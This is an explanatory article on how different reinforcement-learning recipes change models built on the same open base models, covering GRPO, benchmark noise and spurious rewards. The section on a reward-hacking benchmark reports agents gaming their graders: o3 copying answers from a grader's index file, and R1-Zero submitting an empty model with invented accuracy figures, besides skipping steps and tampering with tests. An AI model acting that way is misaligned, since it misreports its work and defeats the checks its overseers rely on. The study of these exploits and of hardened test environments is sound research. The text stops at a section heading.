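# How different reinforcement-learning recipes change the behavior of models built on the same open base model

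## One base model and many training recipes

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs, a *grader* gives each one a numerical score, and an update to the model makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers apply it to language models after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. A *base model* is a model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions or earn rewards. When a company publishes a base model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone with enough hardware can continue training it.

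Since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, dozens of groups have used reinforcement learning to train open base models, often the same few. The resulting models behave differently. Some exploit flaws in the scoring, some write very long answers, and some keep working on a task long after it has failed. Because models built on the same base share their pretraining, comparing them is a rough natural experiment on whether such behavior comes from the base model or from something each group added.

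### From base model to reasoning model or agent

A base model continues text. Given a mathematics question, it may answer, or it may write four more questions in the same style. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes two ways of training DeepSeek-V3-Base to reason step by step. For R1-Zero, the DeepSeek-AI team applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. For R1, they began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples. They then applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned the model again, largely on correct outputs it had produced itself, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 models went through a similar sequence under other names.

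The *starting checkpoint* is the exact set of weights from which reinforcement learning begins. R1-Zero started from the base model and R1 from a fine-tuned model. Other projects start from an instruction-tuned model or a distilled one, which is trained to imitate a stronger model's outputs. Most of these other projects use *RLVR*, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check of the output determines the reward.

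The same procedure produces an agent when the outputs include actions. The model issues a search query or a command, reads the result and continues, perhaps for many turns. In *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), the model can call tools while it solves mathematics problems, and a rule-based verifier scores the whole trajectory.

### Why so many groups start from the same models

Few groups can pay for pretraining. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 open models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. The share of new fine-tunes and adaptations built on Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while the share built on Meta's Llama fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in August 2026, about half of what Alibaba claimed, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded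 open model*. These figures include many kinds of derivatives, so they do not show how many groups used reinforcement learning.

Researchers concentrate on Qwen partly because Alibaba publishes it in many sizes, and the smaller models can be trained on a modest budget. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 7 billion parameters in 27 hours on eight A100 processors. Reinforcement learning also needs a base model that sometimes samples a correct answer, because otherwise there is no success to reinforce. Liu and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the preference for Qwen2.5, whose base models answer questions readily. They suspect that its pretraining data included questions joined to their answers, which would make Qwen2.5 a base model only in a loose sense.

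Researchers also pick a model to suit the experiment. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) tried three candidates and kept Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The Llama model lacked the basic skill, so its failures would have shown only that lack, and the Qwen3 model was already too close to solving the task for training to reveal anything. Such choices are sensible, but they mean that researchers did not assign recipes to base models at random. The published record probably over-represents the base models on which reinforcement learning works quickly.

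### What a recipe contains

A *recipe* is everything a group chooses for a reinforcement-learning run: the starting checkpoint, the tasks, the prompt template, the environment, the grader, the objective, the KL penalty, the limits on length and turns, and the stopping point.

The choice of tasks depends on what the group can grade. DeepSeek-AI used 26,000 mathematics problems but left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The template is the text around each task. Liu and colleagues compared a template that describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks before answering, a template that asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer, and the bare question.

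The *environment* consists of the tasks, instructions, files and tools the model works with during training, but not the grader. For a mathematics problem, it is little more than the question, but for a coding agent it may be a whole software project, including the test files that determine the reward.

A grader is either a *checker*, which is a program, or a *judge*, which is a language model. A checker might compare the final number with a reference answer and return 1 or 0. Developers train some judges on ranked responses solely to give scores. Either kind of grader can accept a wrong output, which is called a *false positive*.

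Limits on response length and number of turns affect what a model can learn, as does the point at which training stops. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports a cap of 1,024 tokens per response. A response that reaches the cap before stating its answer normally gets no reward from an answer checker. For agents, a turn limit restricts how many attempts fit into one episode. The same run also produces a different model if it stops after a hundred steps than if it continues for several thousand.

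*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, sets many recipes side by side. Six of them go back to one base model, Qwen2.5-32B:

| Recipe | Starting checkpoint | Training problems | Algorithm | Reward depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAPO | Base model | Not listed | VAPO | Accuracy |
| VC-PPO | Base model | Not listed | VC-PPO | Accuracy |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Base model | 129,000 | PPO | Accuracy |
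| SRPO | Base model | Not listed | SRPO | Accuracy, format |
| DAPO | Base model | 17,000 | DAPO | Accuracy, length |
| Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview | Model distilled from R1 | 105,000 | GRPO | Accuracy, format |

Skywork's model has the same pretraining as the other five, but its reinforcement learning started from a different checkpoint, one already trained to imitate R1. Any behavior it shows could therefore come from R1 rather than from its own reinforcement learning.

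### One training step, from prompt to weight update

Most of these projects use *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization) or a close variant. *DeepSeekMath* introduced it as a form of PPO (proximal policy optimization) that uses fewer computing resources. PPO, an older method, trains a second model to predict how much reward a response will earn. GRPO drops the second model and scores each response against other responses to the same prompt.

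A step begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt the current model samples a group of G responses; *DeepSeekMath* used 64, and eight will do for an example. The grader gives each response a reward r. The *advantage* of response i then measures how much better it scored than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose two of the eight responses receive a reward of 1 and six receive 0. The mean is 0.25, the population variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.433. Each successful response has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The advantages sum to zero across the group. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the convention used for the standard deviation affects the result. Software that divides by seven instead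 of eight gets a standard deviation of 0.463 and advantages of about +1.62 and −0.54.

When rewards are either 0 or 1, the advantages depend only on the group's success rate. If a fraction q of the group succeeds, each success gets an advantage of √((1−q)/q) and each failure gets −√(q/(1−q)). In a group of eight, a lone success gets +2.65, while each of seven successes gets +0.38. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) stresses that this holds even when every response is wrong.

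The update then changes the weights so as to increase, averaged over the prompts,

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here ρ is the probability of the response under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that sampled it. Raising ρ increases the sum when the advantage is positive, and lowering it does so when the advantage is negative. The clip removes the incentive to go further once ρ has moved by more than ε in the favorable direction, which keeps a single step small. (The original version works token by token and also divides each response's contribution by its length, a detail that bears on long answers.)

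The last term is the *KL penalty*, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the starting checkpoint. Its weight is β, set to 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. Liu and colleagues explain why many recipes leave the penalty out. A learned reward model is reliable only for outputs like those it was trained on, and the penalty helps keep the policy close to them. A rule-based check doesn't have this limitation, they argue, and dropping the penalty saves memory and computation. Even with a KL penalty, the final model can end up far from its starting checkpoint if the reference changes during training. DeepSeek-AI, for example, periodically replaced the reference with the latest model.

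The updated model samples the next batch, and the cycle repeats. The advantage depends only on reward, so a response that passed by a trick gets the same +1.73 as one that solved the problem. When the reward comes at the end, every token in a response receives the same advantage, so a detour or a third recheck on the way to a correct answer becomes more likely along with the steps that were needed.

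### What counts as reward hacking, verbosity and persistence

*Reward hacking* is earning reward by exploiting the grader or the environment without doing the intended task. For example, a coding assistant asked to repair a function that converts dates might add a line that returns the expected result for the one date in the test. The test passes, but the function still converts other dates incorrectly. If a lenient checker accepts an honest mistake, that is a false positive but not reward hacking. To count hacks, researchers need a measure of the intended task that is separate from the reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares observed reward, which was used in training, with hidden reward, which tracks the real goal. It also measures the models before reinforcement learning to distinguish a gap that training produced from one that already existed. Other studies count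 particular exploits, such as edits to test files.

*Verbosity* is measured in tokens per response on a fixed set of questions. A verbose model might use nine paragraphs and three rechecks to calculate that 17% of 250 is 42.5. The average alone can mislead. If nine responses take 500 tokens each and a tenth repeats itself up to a limit of 10,000, the mean is 1,450, though no response is close to that length. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore also reports the share of responses cut off by the limit and the average length of those that ended normally. All of these numbers should be reported alongside the model's accuracy, because extra tokens are useful when they turn a wrong answer into a right one.

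*Persistence* is continuing to work on a task after failure or without a sign of success. For example, an agent asked to book a restaurant table might get an error page and submit the form forty more times. Researchers can count further attempts after the first failure, tool calls before the agent gives up, or refusals to stop. These counts don't measure whether continuing was wise, since forty attempts at a difficult bug may be what the user wanted. They also overlap with measures of verbosity, because an answer that abandons one method and tries another is longer and contains a further attempt.

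### Three kinds of evidence

*Sibling models* are trained from the same base model with different recipes. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists two descendants of Qwen2.5-7B among its public examples: a SimpleRL-Zoo model trained with GRPO and an Open-Reasoner-Zero model trained with PPO. If two such models differ by more than chance, pretraining alone cannot explain the difference, because they share it. The algorithm may not explain it either, because the training data also differed. SimpleRL-Zoo used about 8,000 problems, while Open-Reasoner-Zero collected 129,000. A trait that siblings share is also weak evidence, because it may come from the base model or from training data that the groups drew from the same public collections. Chance is another possible explanation, since a released model usually comes from a single run.

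Runs that change only one component can better isolate its effect. For example, a researcher might change the grader, keep the starting checkpoint and the rest of the recipe the same, and repeat each version with several *seeds*, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. A difference well beyond the spread between seeds is then an effect of the grader for that checkpoint and recipe, but it may not carry over to others. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) used only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and says that studying a single model helped isolate the training dynamics, but that its conclusions may not hold for other model families or sizes.

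A *crossed design* applies several recipes to several base models. Suppose that a new grader adds 200 tokens to the average answer on a Qwen model. If it also adds about 200 on a Llama model, the grader probably causes the increase on its own. If it adds none, the effect depends on the combination of grader and base model, which an experiment on Qwen alone could not show. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a crossed design, running the same algorithms on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Zeng and colleagues applied only one recipe to ten base models, though they gave four of the models simpler prompts to keep training stable.

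Even a crossed design with four recipes, five base models and three seeds takes sixty training runs, and the number of seeds is the easiest thing to cut. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) compares ways of selecting and weighting training data across several base models, with twelve seeds on Qwen2.5-7B and three on the other Qwen2.5 sizes. The paper treats the three-seed results as a guide to the direction of effects and bases its statistical claims on the 7B model alone.

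## Comparing released models that share a base

The closest thing to a natural experiment on reward hacking involves two models built on DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek-AI made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, while DeepSeek-V3 is the company's general chat model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested both on the same tasks with the same tools, along with 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. R1-Zero used an exploit in 13.9% of its runs and V3 in 0.6%.

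### What the benchmark counts as an exploit

Each model worked as an agent in a sandbox without network access, with a shell, a Python interpreter, permission to read and write files, and 15 minutes per task. The system prompt pointed it to a specification file and did not mention evaluation or monitoring. The tasks belong to four families: data pipelines, log forensics, performance optimization and reconstructing datasets from scattered files. Each family has six steps. In the data-pipeline family, the agent cleans raw event logs, checks them against a contract, extracts features, trains a simple model, evaluates it on hidden data and tests it on corrupted data. Thaman ran the steps separately and also in chains of up to seven, where later steps need the output of earlier ones.

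A set of automatic rules searches the log of every run for six kinds of exploit:

- taking answers from metadata that lies near the task
- tampering with the code that does the measuring
- skipping or faking required steps
- exploiting weaknesses in the output parser
- tailoring the answer to the visible checks
- disrupting the evaluation

One log-forensics task asks for the identifiers of certain requests in a 50 MB log. Doing this properly takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the directory, found an index file meant for the grader and copied the identifiers from it in two calls. On a data-pipeline task, R1-Zero read the submission checker, which never loaded the trained model, and then submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures.

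The benchmark counts shortcuts whether or not they earn a reward, so it covers more than reward hacking in the usual sense. The identifiers o3 submitted were correct, so its run counted as both a success and an exploit. An attempt to crash the grader also counts, although it earns no reward. Thaman checked the rules by hand on 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs and found no missed exploits and three false alarms. All three were borderline cases in which the agent listed a directory but did not use the metadata. V3's exploits were mostly of this metadata type, while R1-Zero mostly skipped steps and tampered. If false alarms distorted the comparison, they probably raised V3's rate and made the gap look smaller.

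### Harder tasks and a hardened environment

Every step also has a hard version, with more data, more decoy files and tighter limits on time and memory. The shortcuts stay the same, but honest work takes longer. The median successful honest run needed 23 tool calls instead of 12. All 13 models used exploits more often on the hard versions. V3's rate rose from 0.6% to 3.9%, and R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%. R1-Zero's rate was about 23 times V3's on the standard tasks but only about six times on the hard ones. V3 could evidently still take shortcuts after post-training, and it took them more often when the honest route was longer.

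Thaman also ran the same tasks in a hardened environment that write-protects the files used for grading, rejects malformed output, hides metadata from the agent, randomizes intermediate outputs and verifies each step. Across all 13 models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate changed little, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Protecting the grading files and tightening the parser alone reduced the exploit rate to 3.8%. Restricting file access alone reduced it to 4.1%, step verification to 4.4% and randomized outputs to 5.2%.

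The 6.5% figure matches neither average of the individual models' rates, 4.6% on the standard tasks and 9.2% on the hard ones, but a mixture of the two task sets could explain it. Even from 4.6%, a drop to 0.8% would remove more than four-fifths of the exploits. A model's rate on this benchmark therefore depends heavily on which exploits the environment allows, and the 13.9% for R1-Zero is not a fixed property of its weights.

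### Whether the numbers hold up

The overall gap is probably not due to chance. Thaman's confidence intervals are consistent with about 275 scored runs per model: 240 single steps (ten instances of each of the 24 steps) and 35 chains. At that size, 13.9% is about 38 exploits and 0.6% is fewer than two. Runs that share an instance may have similar results, which would make the evidence weaker than 275 independent runs. But even if only the 40 instances and 35 chains count as independent, a split of ten exploits to none would occur about once in 700 comparisons if the two models had the same exploit rate.

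The rates for individual task families have a problem, however. Thaman reports these:

| Task family | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| Log forensics | 0.8% | 14.0% |
| Performance optimization | 0.7% | 15.8% |
| Multi-file reconstruction | 0.5% | 13.5% |

Ten instances of six steps make 60 runs per family. A single exploit would be 1.7% of those runs, so a rate between 0.4% and 0.8% is impossible. Four families with nonzero rates also require at least four exploits, which would be 1.5% of 275 runs instead of 0.6%. Even if all 35 chains came from one family and every step in them counted separately, that family would have 200 runs and one exploit would be 0.5%, so the stated sample sizes can't produce V3's 0.4%.

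Thaman may have done more runs than the paper describes or calculated the percentages differently. Until someone checks the run logs, the claim that the gap appears in all four families deserves less weight than the overall gap, which would still be large even if V3 had four or five exploits instead of two.

### Whether reinforcement learning explains the gap

Thaman describes V3's post-training as focused on supervised fine-tuning and R1-Zero's as reinforcement learning from the base model. He calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in their whole post-training. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-AI also trained V3 with reinforcement learning, using GRPO on prompts about coding, mathematics, writing, role-playing and question answering. The data for V3's reward model included the reasoning behind each reward, which the team says helps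 reduce reward hacking on some tasks. On open-ended prompts, V3 itself judged answers by voting, guided by written principles.

V3 also learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 series, reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning. When the team tested this kind of distillation on an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, accuracy on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and the average response grew from 769 tokens to 1,510.

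R1-Zero had a much narrower recipe. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques (2025)* lists two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. According to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the tasks included 17,000 programming-contest problems with hidden tests and 8,000 bugs from GitHub whose fixes had to pass unit tests.

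Several things could therefore explain the gap. R1-Zero may have learned to produce whatever passes because its rewards were based only on outcomes. V3's fine-tuning and preference rewards may have suppressed shortcuts that the base model would otherwise take. V3 may also be better at following multi-step specifications because it was trained on examples of instruction-following and R1-Zero was not. The 15-minute limit may have constrained R1-Zero more if it spent more of that time reasoning. R1-Zero's reasoning mentioned time constraints in the episode with the invented accuracy figures.

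DeepSeek-R1 and V3-Base would help to separate these explanations, but neither is among the 13 models. DeepSeek-R1 had reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks as well as fine-tuning and preference rewards. If its rate were close to V3's, the lack of fine-tuning or preference training would explain R1-Zero's behavior better than reinforcement learning itself. V3-Base would show the propensity that V3 and R1-Zero started with, if a prompt could get it to use the tools at all.

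Thaman finds differences in the same direction within other companies' model lines. For example, GPT-4o used exploits in 0.9% of runs and o3 in 11.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash used them in 0.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 4.6%. These pairs are weaker evidence than the DeepSeek pair because outsiders can't verify what the models share. Thaman classes Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 as models for which reinforcement learning is one part of a broader pipeline. Neither used exploits on the standard tasks, so reinforcement learning evidently does not lead to a high exploit rate in every recipe.

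### Ranking the descendants of Qwen2.5

A single pair of models can't show which difference between them mattered. Many more models are built on Qwen2.5, but researchers have mostly compared them on mathematics, not reward hacking. Those results are still useful because they show how often a reported difference between models with the same base remains when it is measured fairly.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) traced 21 reasoning models back to their starting checkpoints and found that all descend from Qwen2.5. Eleven were trained with supervised fine-tuning and ten with reinforcement learning. Seven of those ten started from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (a base model with extra mathematical training) on outputs from R1. The developers had tested their models under very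 different conditions. Temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, ranged from 0 to 0.7, and the length limit ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. Some developers averaged 64 attempts at each question, while others made one.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested a larger set of models with the same software, using the appropriate template and tuned sampling settings for each model. The results below are average accuracies in percent, with the standard deviation across repeated tests. AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year, and MATH-500 has 500 problems.

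| Starting checkpoint | Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | No further training | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
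| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | No further training | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 8.7 ± 3.9 | 64.3 ± 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 ± 5.2 | 10.7 ± 3.4 | 76.9 ± 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LIMR | 30.7 ± 3.2 | 7.8 ± 3.3 | 76.5 ± 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero | 28.0 ± 3.1 | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 79.4 ± 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No further training | 3.3 ± 3.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 64.6 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 14.0 ± 2.1 | 4.3 ± 2.7 | 77.9 ± 0.8 |
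| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 19.7 ± 2.9 | 15.7 ± 2.7 | 83.9 ± 1.1 |

Reinforcement learning clearly improved the Qwen2.5 base models. It did much less for the distilled model, where Hochlehnert and colleagues accept only DeepScaleR's improvement as robust, although FastCuRL scored within about three points of DeepScaleR on all six tests they used. Some models that share a base differ by more than the noise in the tests. Open-Reasoner-Zero beat SimpleRL-Zoo by 11 points on AIME 2025, though their algorithms and training data also differed.

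Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, retested several of the same models with their own setup. On AIME 2024, Open-RS3 scored 30.9%, down from the 46.7% its developers had reported, and DeepScaleR scored 38.5%, down from 43.1%. Both new scores are within two points of those Hochlehnert and colleagues found. Other models scored about as well as reported, including DAPO-Qwen-32B, which scored 51.6% against a reported 50.0%.

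### How much of a difference is chance

One AIME question is worth 3.3 points. If a model has a 30% chance of answering each of the 30 questions correctly, the standard deviation of its score on a single pass is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{30}} \approx 0.084,$$

or about 8 points. Roughly 95% of such scores would fall between 14% and 46%. The difference between two equally good models, each tested once on its own set of questions, has a standard deviation of about 12 points. A ten-point lead from one pass is therefore unremarkable.

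Repeated tests remove only some of this error. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 28.7%, for which the formula gives an error of 8.3 points, but its scores varied by only 4.8 points between seeds. Changing the seed changes the model's sampled answers but not the questions, and a model may solve some questions almost every time and others almost never. Averaging ten passes reduces the 4.8 points to 1.5. The remaining error, about 6.7 points, comes from which 30 questions are on the exam, so more passes won't reduce it. Some of it cancels when two siblings answer the same questions, and testing them on another year's exam helps with the rest.

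Evaluation settings add further error. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that accuracy varied by up to 15 points with temperature. Running the same test on different computing clusters changed one Open-RS model's score by up to 8 points. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that hardware can matter because a tiny rounding difference in an early token can lead the model to a different chain of reasoning. Changing the evaluation software made no difference to R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's score but changed another model's from 22.2% to 17.7%.

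Varying these test seeds and settings doesn't show how much a model would change if its developers repeated the training with another seed. Similarly, running the benchmark more times would measure the released R1-Zero's exploit rate more precisely, but it couldn't show whether a second R1-Zero trained with the same recipe would behave similarly.

### When the starting score is too low

An improvement also looks too large if researchers underestimate the model they started from. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular reinforcement-learning papers in a 2025 post, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*. Most of the papers reported a score for the starting model well below the one in Alibaba's releases or in standardized tests. In several, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested properly. The likely causes include a poor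 prompt format, a parser that misses correct answers, unsuitable sampling settings and a short token limit. If fixing these problems raises the score as much as training does, the training may have taught the model little beyond the format of the test.

A paper on random rewards reported that training with correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 28.8 points, from about 49%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the model before this training, which would reduce the gain to about 14 points.

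The critique has its own weakness, because it takes the starting score from one setup and the trained score from another. A better setup might have raised the trained score too. The fair test is to run both models in the same setup. Hochlehnert and colleagues did this for three other recipes on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that training raised MATH-500 scores by 12 to 15 points, about half the headline figure.

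### What else differs between siblings, and how to control for it

DeepScaleR and the smaller Oat-Zero model both descend from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but they started reinforcement learning from different checkpoints. DeepScaleR started from a distilled model that scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 and reached 37.0%, a gain of 8.3 points. Oat-Zero started from the base model, which scored 11.3%, and reached 16.0%, a gain of 4.7 points. Most of the gap between their final scores therefore existed before reinforcement learning. To control for this, researchers can start both recipes from identical weights. For existing models, they can at least test each starting checkpoint alongside the final model, on behavior as well as accuracy.

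A model that imitates a teacher can pick up habits that look like effects of reinforcement learning. Tu and colleagues counted the factual questions that models declined to attempt. Among 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, the instruction-tuned version left 1,136 unanswered, a version fine-tuned on R1's outputs left 102, and a reinforcement-learning model left 103, so imitation alone was enough to produce the low figure. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered and R1 only 81, but R1 had both supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning and reinforcement learning, so this comparison can't separate their effects. To separate them, developers would have to give each recipe the same teacher data, or none, and test the model after every stage.

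A model trained without supervised examples may still have learned from other models' answers. DeepSeek-AI found that web pages in V3-Base's pretraining data contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI models. V3 and R1-Zero share that data, so it can't by itself explain the differences between them, but it may have partly shaped how R1-Zero reasons.

The base model's pretraining data may have been contaminated with the test questions. Tu and colleagues gave models only the first 80% of each question and checked whether they still produced the right answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 58% of MATH-500 correctly this way, not far below the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured with complete questions. It got none right on AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's release. With the same truncation, a small Llama 3 model scored 2.8% on MATH-500 and zero on AIME 2025.

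Memorization is the most natural explanation, although AIME is also much harder and the last fifth of a question sometimes contains only formatting instructions. Contamination shared by sibling models can still bias a comparison between them, because one recipe may bring out memorized answers more effectively than another. Using questions written after all the models' training data were collected would remove the problem. Tests of reward hacking would likewise need new tasks with new loopholes.

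If a group trains and tests a model with an unusual prompt template, some of the improvement may come from the model getting used to that template. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models lost accuracy without their chat template, whereas base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better with no template. Thaman gave all 13 models the same system prompt, though DeepSeek-AI had trained R1-Zero with a template in which the model reasons and then answers. Testing every model with every template and reporting all the results would control for this. If R1-Zero's exploit rate stayed near 14% under both its own template and the benchmark's, the template would be a much less plausible explanation for that rate.

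A training run produces many saved checkpoints, and developers choose which to release. If ten checkpoints are equally good and the developers test each once on AIME, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, the best score will be about 7 points above the true average by luck alone. LIMR gained 10 points on AIME 2024 and lost about 1 on AIME 2025. Selecting a checkpoint on the older exam could produce this pattern, but so could contamination. Developers can avoid selection bias by fixing the stopping point in advance, or by choosing the checkpoint on one set of questions and reporting results on another. A checkpoint chosen for high accuracy may also exploit the grader more, so the same rule should apply to measurements of behavior.

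**Undocumented environments.** DeepSeek-AI's description of the 8,000 bug-fixing tasks doesn't specify how often a patch could pass the tests without fixing the bug. If this happened often, R1-Zero may have learned to exploit tests during training and then done the same on Thaman's tasks. If it almost never happened, the exploits on Thaman's tasks must have another cause. Published tasks, graders and training logs would let other researchers count the successful exploits, close the loopholes and repeat the training. Most groups can't afford to repeat it on a model the size of V3, which has 671 billion parameters, so experiments that change only the grader use much smaller models.

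## The same recipe on different base models

Applying one recipe to several base models shows how much of the outcome depends on what each model learned beforehand. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards of 1 or 0 assigned at random, regardless of the response. The model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded, according to the paper's February 2026 revision. On Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, rewards unrelated to correctness often produced no gain.

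### Five rewards on ten models

Shao and colleagues used ten models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: four from the Qwen2.5 family, four Llama 3 models and two OLMo 2 models. They trained all ten with GRPO on the same questions, with 16 responses per question and no KL penalty. Only the reward changed. Depending on the run, a response earned it

- by giving the correct answer
- by matching the answer the model gave most often before training, right or wrong (majority vote)
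- by matching a common answer that was wrong
- by putting any answer in a box
- by chance, with a probability of one half

All five rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy, even the one given for wrong answers. The general Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with every non-random reward. The OLMo models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers, and the Llama models gained little or got worse when the reward had nothing to do with correctness.

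The ranking of the rewards depended on when training stopped. After 150 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 71.4% with the reward for boxed answers and 65.0% with random rewards. After 300 steps, it scored about 63% with the reward for boxed answers and 71% with random rewards.

The gains are probably overstated, because the starting score of 49.4% is well below what Hochlehnert and colleagues measured. The starting score is also very sensitive to the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt improves the untrained model's performance by 19.4%.

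### How clipping can strengthen a habit

When rewards are random, a response's advantage is unrelated to its content and averages zero. Shao and colleagues argue that the updates still don't cancel out, because of the clip in GRPO.

GRPO samples a batch of responses and then makes several updates from it. Suppose the first few updates have raised a token's probability by more than 20%, so that the ratio ρ is above 1.2. The clip now sets the token's gradient to zero if its response has a positive advantage, but if the advantage is negative, the gradient remains and lowers the probability. With random rewards, the average effect is therefore to lower the probability. When ρ falls below 0.8, the average effect is to raise it. Between these limits, the effects still cancel on average.

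Clipping affects common and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which is impossible to reach, so clipping can push it up but never down. A token with a probability of 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024, so a rise of less than half a percentage point is enough to trigger a downward push. Random updates change both probabilities, but clipping repeatedly reverses the rare token's gains. Over many steps, the model becomes more likely to write what it already tended to write.

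For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit is to solve a problem by writing Python and then writing down what the program would print, although no interpreter runs it. Before training, 65% of its answers to MATH-500 contained Python. After training with spurious rewards, more than 90% did, and with random rewards the share reached 95.6%. The habit happens to go with correct answers: the untrained model was right in 60.9% of responses with code and 28.0% of those without. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for responses without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.)

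If those two accuracies stayed the same while the share of code rose to 95.6%, the overall score would be

$$0.956 \times 60.9 + 0.044 \times 28.0 \approx 59.5\%,$$

a gain of about 10 points. The change in style would then account for roughly half of the 21.4 points. Averaged over several rewards, Shao and colleagues attribute 58.3% of the gain to questions on which the model switched from words to code.

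Starting each response with a sentence that announces a solution in Python also induced the habit of writing code, without any training. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 41.6% to 22.2%. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92.2% of its answers, and those answers were less accurate than the ones without code. Writing code more often would therefore help one model and hurt another, even within the Qwen2.5 family.

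Code use does not fully explain the gains, however. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only responses without Python, the gain from rewarding boxed answers disappeared, but rewarding wrong answers still improved MATH-500 scores as much as before. They suggest that training also reduces repetition, which would help with or without code.

### Tests of the clipping explanation

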